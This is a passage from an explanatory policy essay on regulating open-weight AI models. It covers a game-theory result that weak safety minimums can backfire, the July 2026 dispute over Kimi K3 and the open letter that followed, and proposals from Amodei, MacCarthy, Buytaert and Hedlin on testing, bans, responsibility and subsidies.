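| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Specialist must reach 1 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
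| Creator must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The fall from 0.5 to 0.49 is small, but a lower minimum can reduce safety more. With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety, and a minimum of 0.38 reduces it by 24%. Below 0.375, the creator does better to keep investing, so the rule has no effect.

Laufer and colleagues proved that for any revenue split that gives every company a share, at least one weak rule will backfire. They also found the effect when they simulated 49,686 versions of a game in which companies could invest in performance as well as safety.

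Applying a minimum to the creator too removes the problem. If the creator must reach 0.25, the level it chose without regulation, it can't leave all the work to the specialist, and final safety returns to 0.5. Stronger rules for both can make both companies better off, as in the last row of the table. The companies would like to make such an agreement themselves, but without a rule the specialist's promise isn't believable, because it gains by stopping early once the creator has done its part.

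#### What the model assumes

The model is theoretical and provides no evidence that any actual law has reduced safety. It assumes that customers pay more for safer products and that specialists never make a system less safe. But some deployers remove safeguards because their customers want unfiltered output.

The model also assumes that every specialist either obeys the rule or leaves the market, which is unrealistic if regulators can't trace breaches. Suppose a creator supplies many specialists on equal terms, and 40% of them ignore the 0.49 minimum because nobody can identify them. The creator's best choice is then a safety level of 0.1. Specialists that obey reach 0.49, the others reach 0.35, and the average is 0.43. Poor attribution therefore makes the rule backfire more, although the creator now invests something instead of nothing.

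The result applies less clearly to open weights. In this model, a developer that gives its weights away and earns nothing from specialists has no financial reason to invest in safety even without regulation, so a rule for specialists can't make it invest less. But some developers earn money from open weights. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, sells API access, and its licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement, according to Sharma.

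### Limiting which weights developers release

Since developers can't recall published weights, regulators could try to stop the release of the most dangerous models. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of access, with full release only when credible evidence shows that people can manage the risks. This approach needs a common standard, because one company can currently publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Limits on release don't require anyone to identify a deployer, but they burden every lawful user who wanted the model.

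#### The dispute of July 2026

The question became urgent in Washington after July 16, 2026, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model that came close to the best American ones. Officials began to discuss sanctions and trade restrictions. On July 22, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Critics, including the Trump adviser David Sacks, replied that the resulting rules could protect the largest companies from competition.

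Two days later, technology companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft hosts on its website. The signatories eventually numbered more than 230 and included Nvidia, Meta, Google and, despite its earlier warnings, OpenAI. They admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that banning open weights would be the wrong response, for several reasons:

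- Defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the ones attackers use.
- Outside researchers can examine open models and find weaknesses that a closed provider might miss or conceal.
- If everyone relies on a few closed models, a failure in one of them affects a great many people.

The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard is reasonable for most breaches but poor for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, because the harm would not be demonstrated until the pandemic happened. Many signatories also have a commercial interest in open weights. For example, Hugging Face, GitHub and Amazon all host models or code and could face new costs if the law made hosts responsible.

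Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) described Anthropic as the most prominent company not to sign. In a July 27 statement, Amodei denied that the company had ever advocated banning open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He thinks stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about malicious users, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

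Amodei wants mandatory pre-release testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks, with less capable models exempt. He also calls for tighter controls on chip sales to China and on industrial-scale distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). These measures would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, but that doesn't make the case for testing wrong.

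The main disagreement with the letter is over whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more, particularly in biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly while a defence would take years. Amodei has the stronger argument here, because the answer probably differs between dangers and testing can examine each one separately.

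#### What should happen to a model that fails

Testing achieves little if a developer can publish a model that fails. MacCarthy also opposes a general ban on open weights, but would outlaw particular models that fail a safety assessment and make passing a condition of access to the American market. MacCarthy answers the objection that users can strip out an open model's safeguards by arguing that people can remove a closed model's safeguards too, through fine-tuning or distillation.

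The reply is only partly convincing, because a provider that hosts a closed model can refuse a fine-tuning request or close the account, but neither step works against someone who has a copy of the weights. Assessors should therefore test an open model both before and after someone tries to remove its safeguards.

American law may limit what a ban could cover. It is unclear whether model weights count as speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) recommends building constitutional speech protections into any licensing system. Sharma doubts that a true ban on downloads would be lawful and points out that every restriction Congress has enacted on Chinese models works through the government's own purchases.

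#### Responsibility that follows control

Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source web publishing software Drupal, thinks the debate puts too much emphasis on release. In *Responsibility follows control* (dri.es), Buytaert argues that everyone should answer for the decisions they control. Developers would be responsible for testing and release, hosting sites for showing where a model came from, product builders for what an agent may do, and users for deliberate misuse. A person who uses Drupal to run a fraudulent website is responsible for the fraud, but the Drupal project is responsible for how it handles security flaws.

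This is a fair way to divide responsibility, and it fits the results of the backfiring model, in which duties on both companies work better than duties on one. But knowing that a user is responsible doesn't help if nobody can find the user. Holding the developer liable instead would contradict the principle unless the developer had also made a bad decision, such as releasing a dangerous model without testing it.

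Buytaert accepts that for a catastrophic danger, release could be the last moment when anyone has meaningful control. Buytaert thinks a government should block a release only with clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026, Buytaert had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had crossed that threshold, but thought one eventually would.

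The second condition is hard to meet when another country may publish a similar model. Britain's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that recent Chinese open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If China doesn't adopt similar limits, keeping an American model closed may delay attackers by only a few months. That could be long enough to repair some software, but not to prepare for a pandemic.

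Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, proposes that the US government pay American developers to make safer open-weight models. The government would commit tens of billions of dollars in advance, but pay only when developers delivered models that met set standards for safety and performance. Hedlin also argues that China would be more likely to accept common safety rules if the United States had its own advanced open-weight models that would be subject to the same rules.

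The payment would go to a known developer for a result the government could test, so it wouldn't depend on tracing anyone. The payment would work only if the safeguards survived attempts to remove them, and deployers that didn't want the safeguards could still choose an older or less restricted model.
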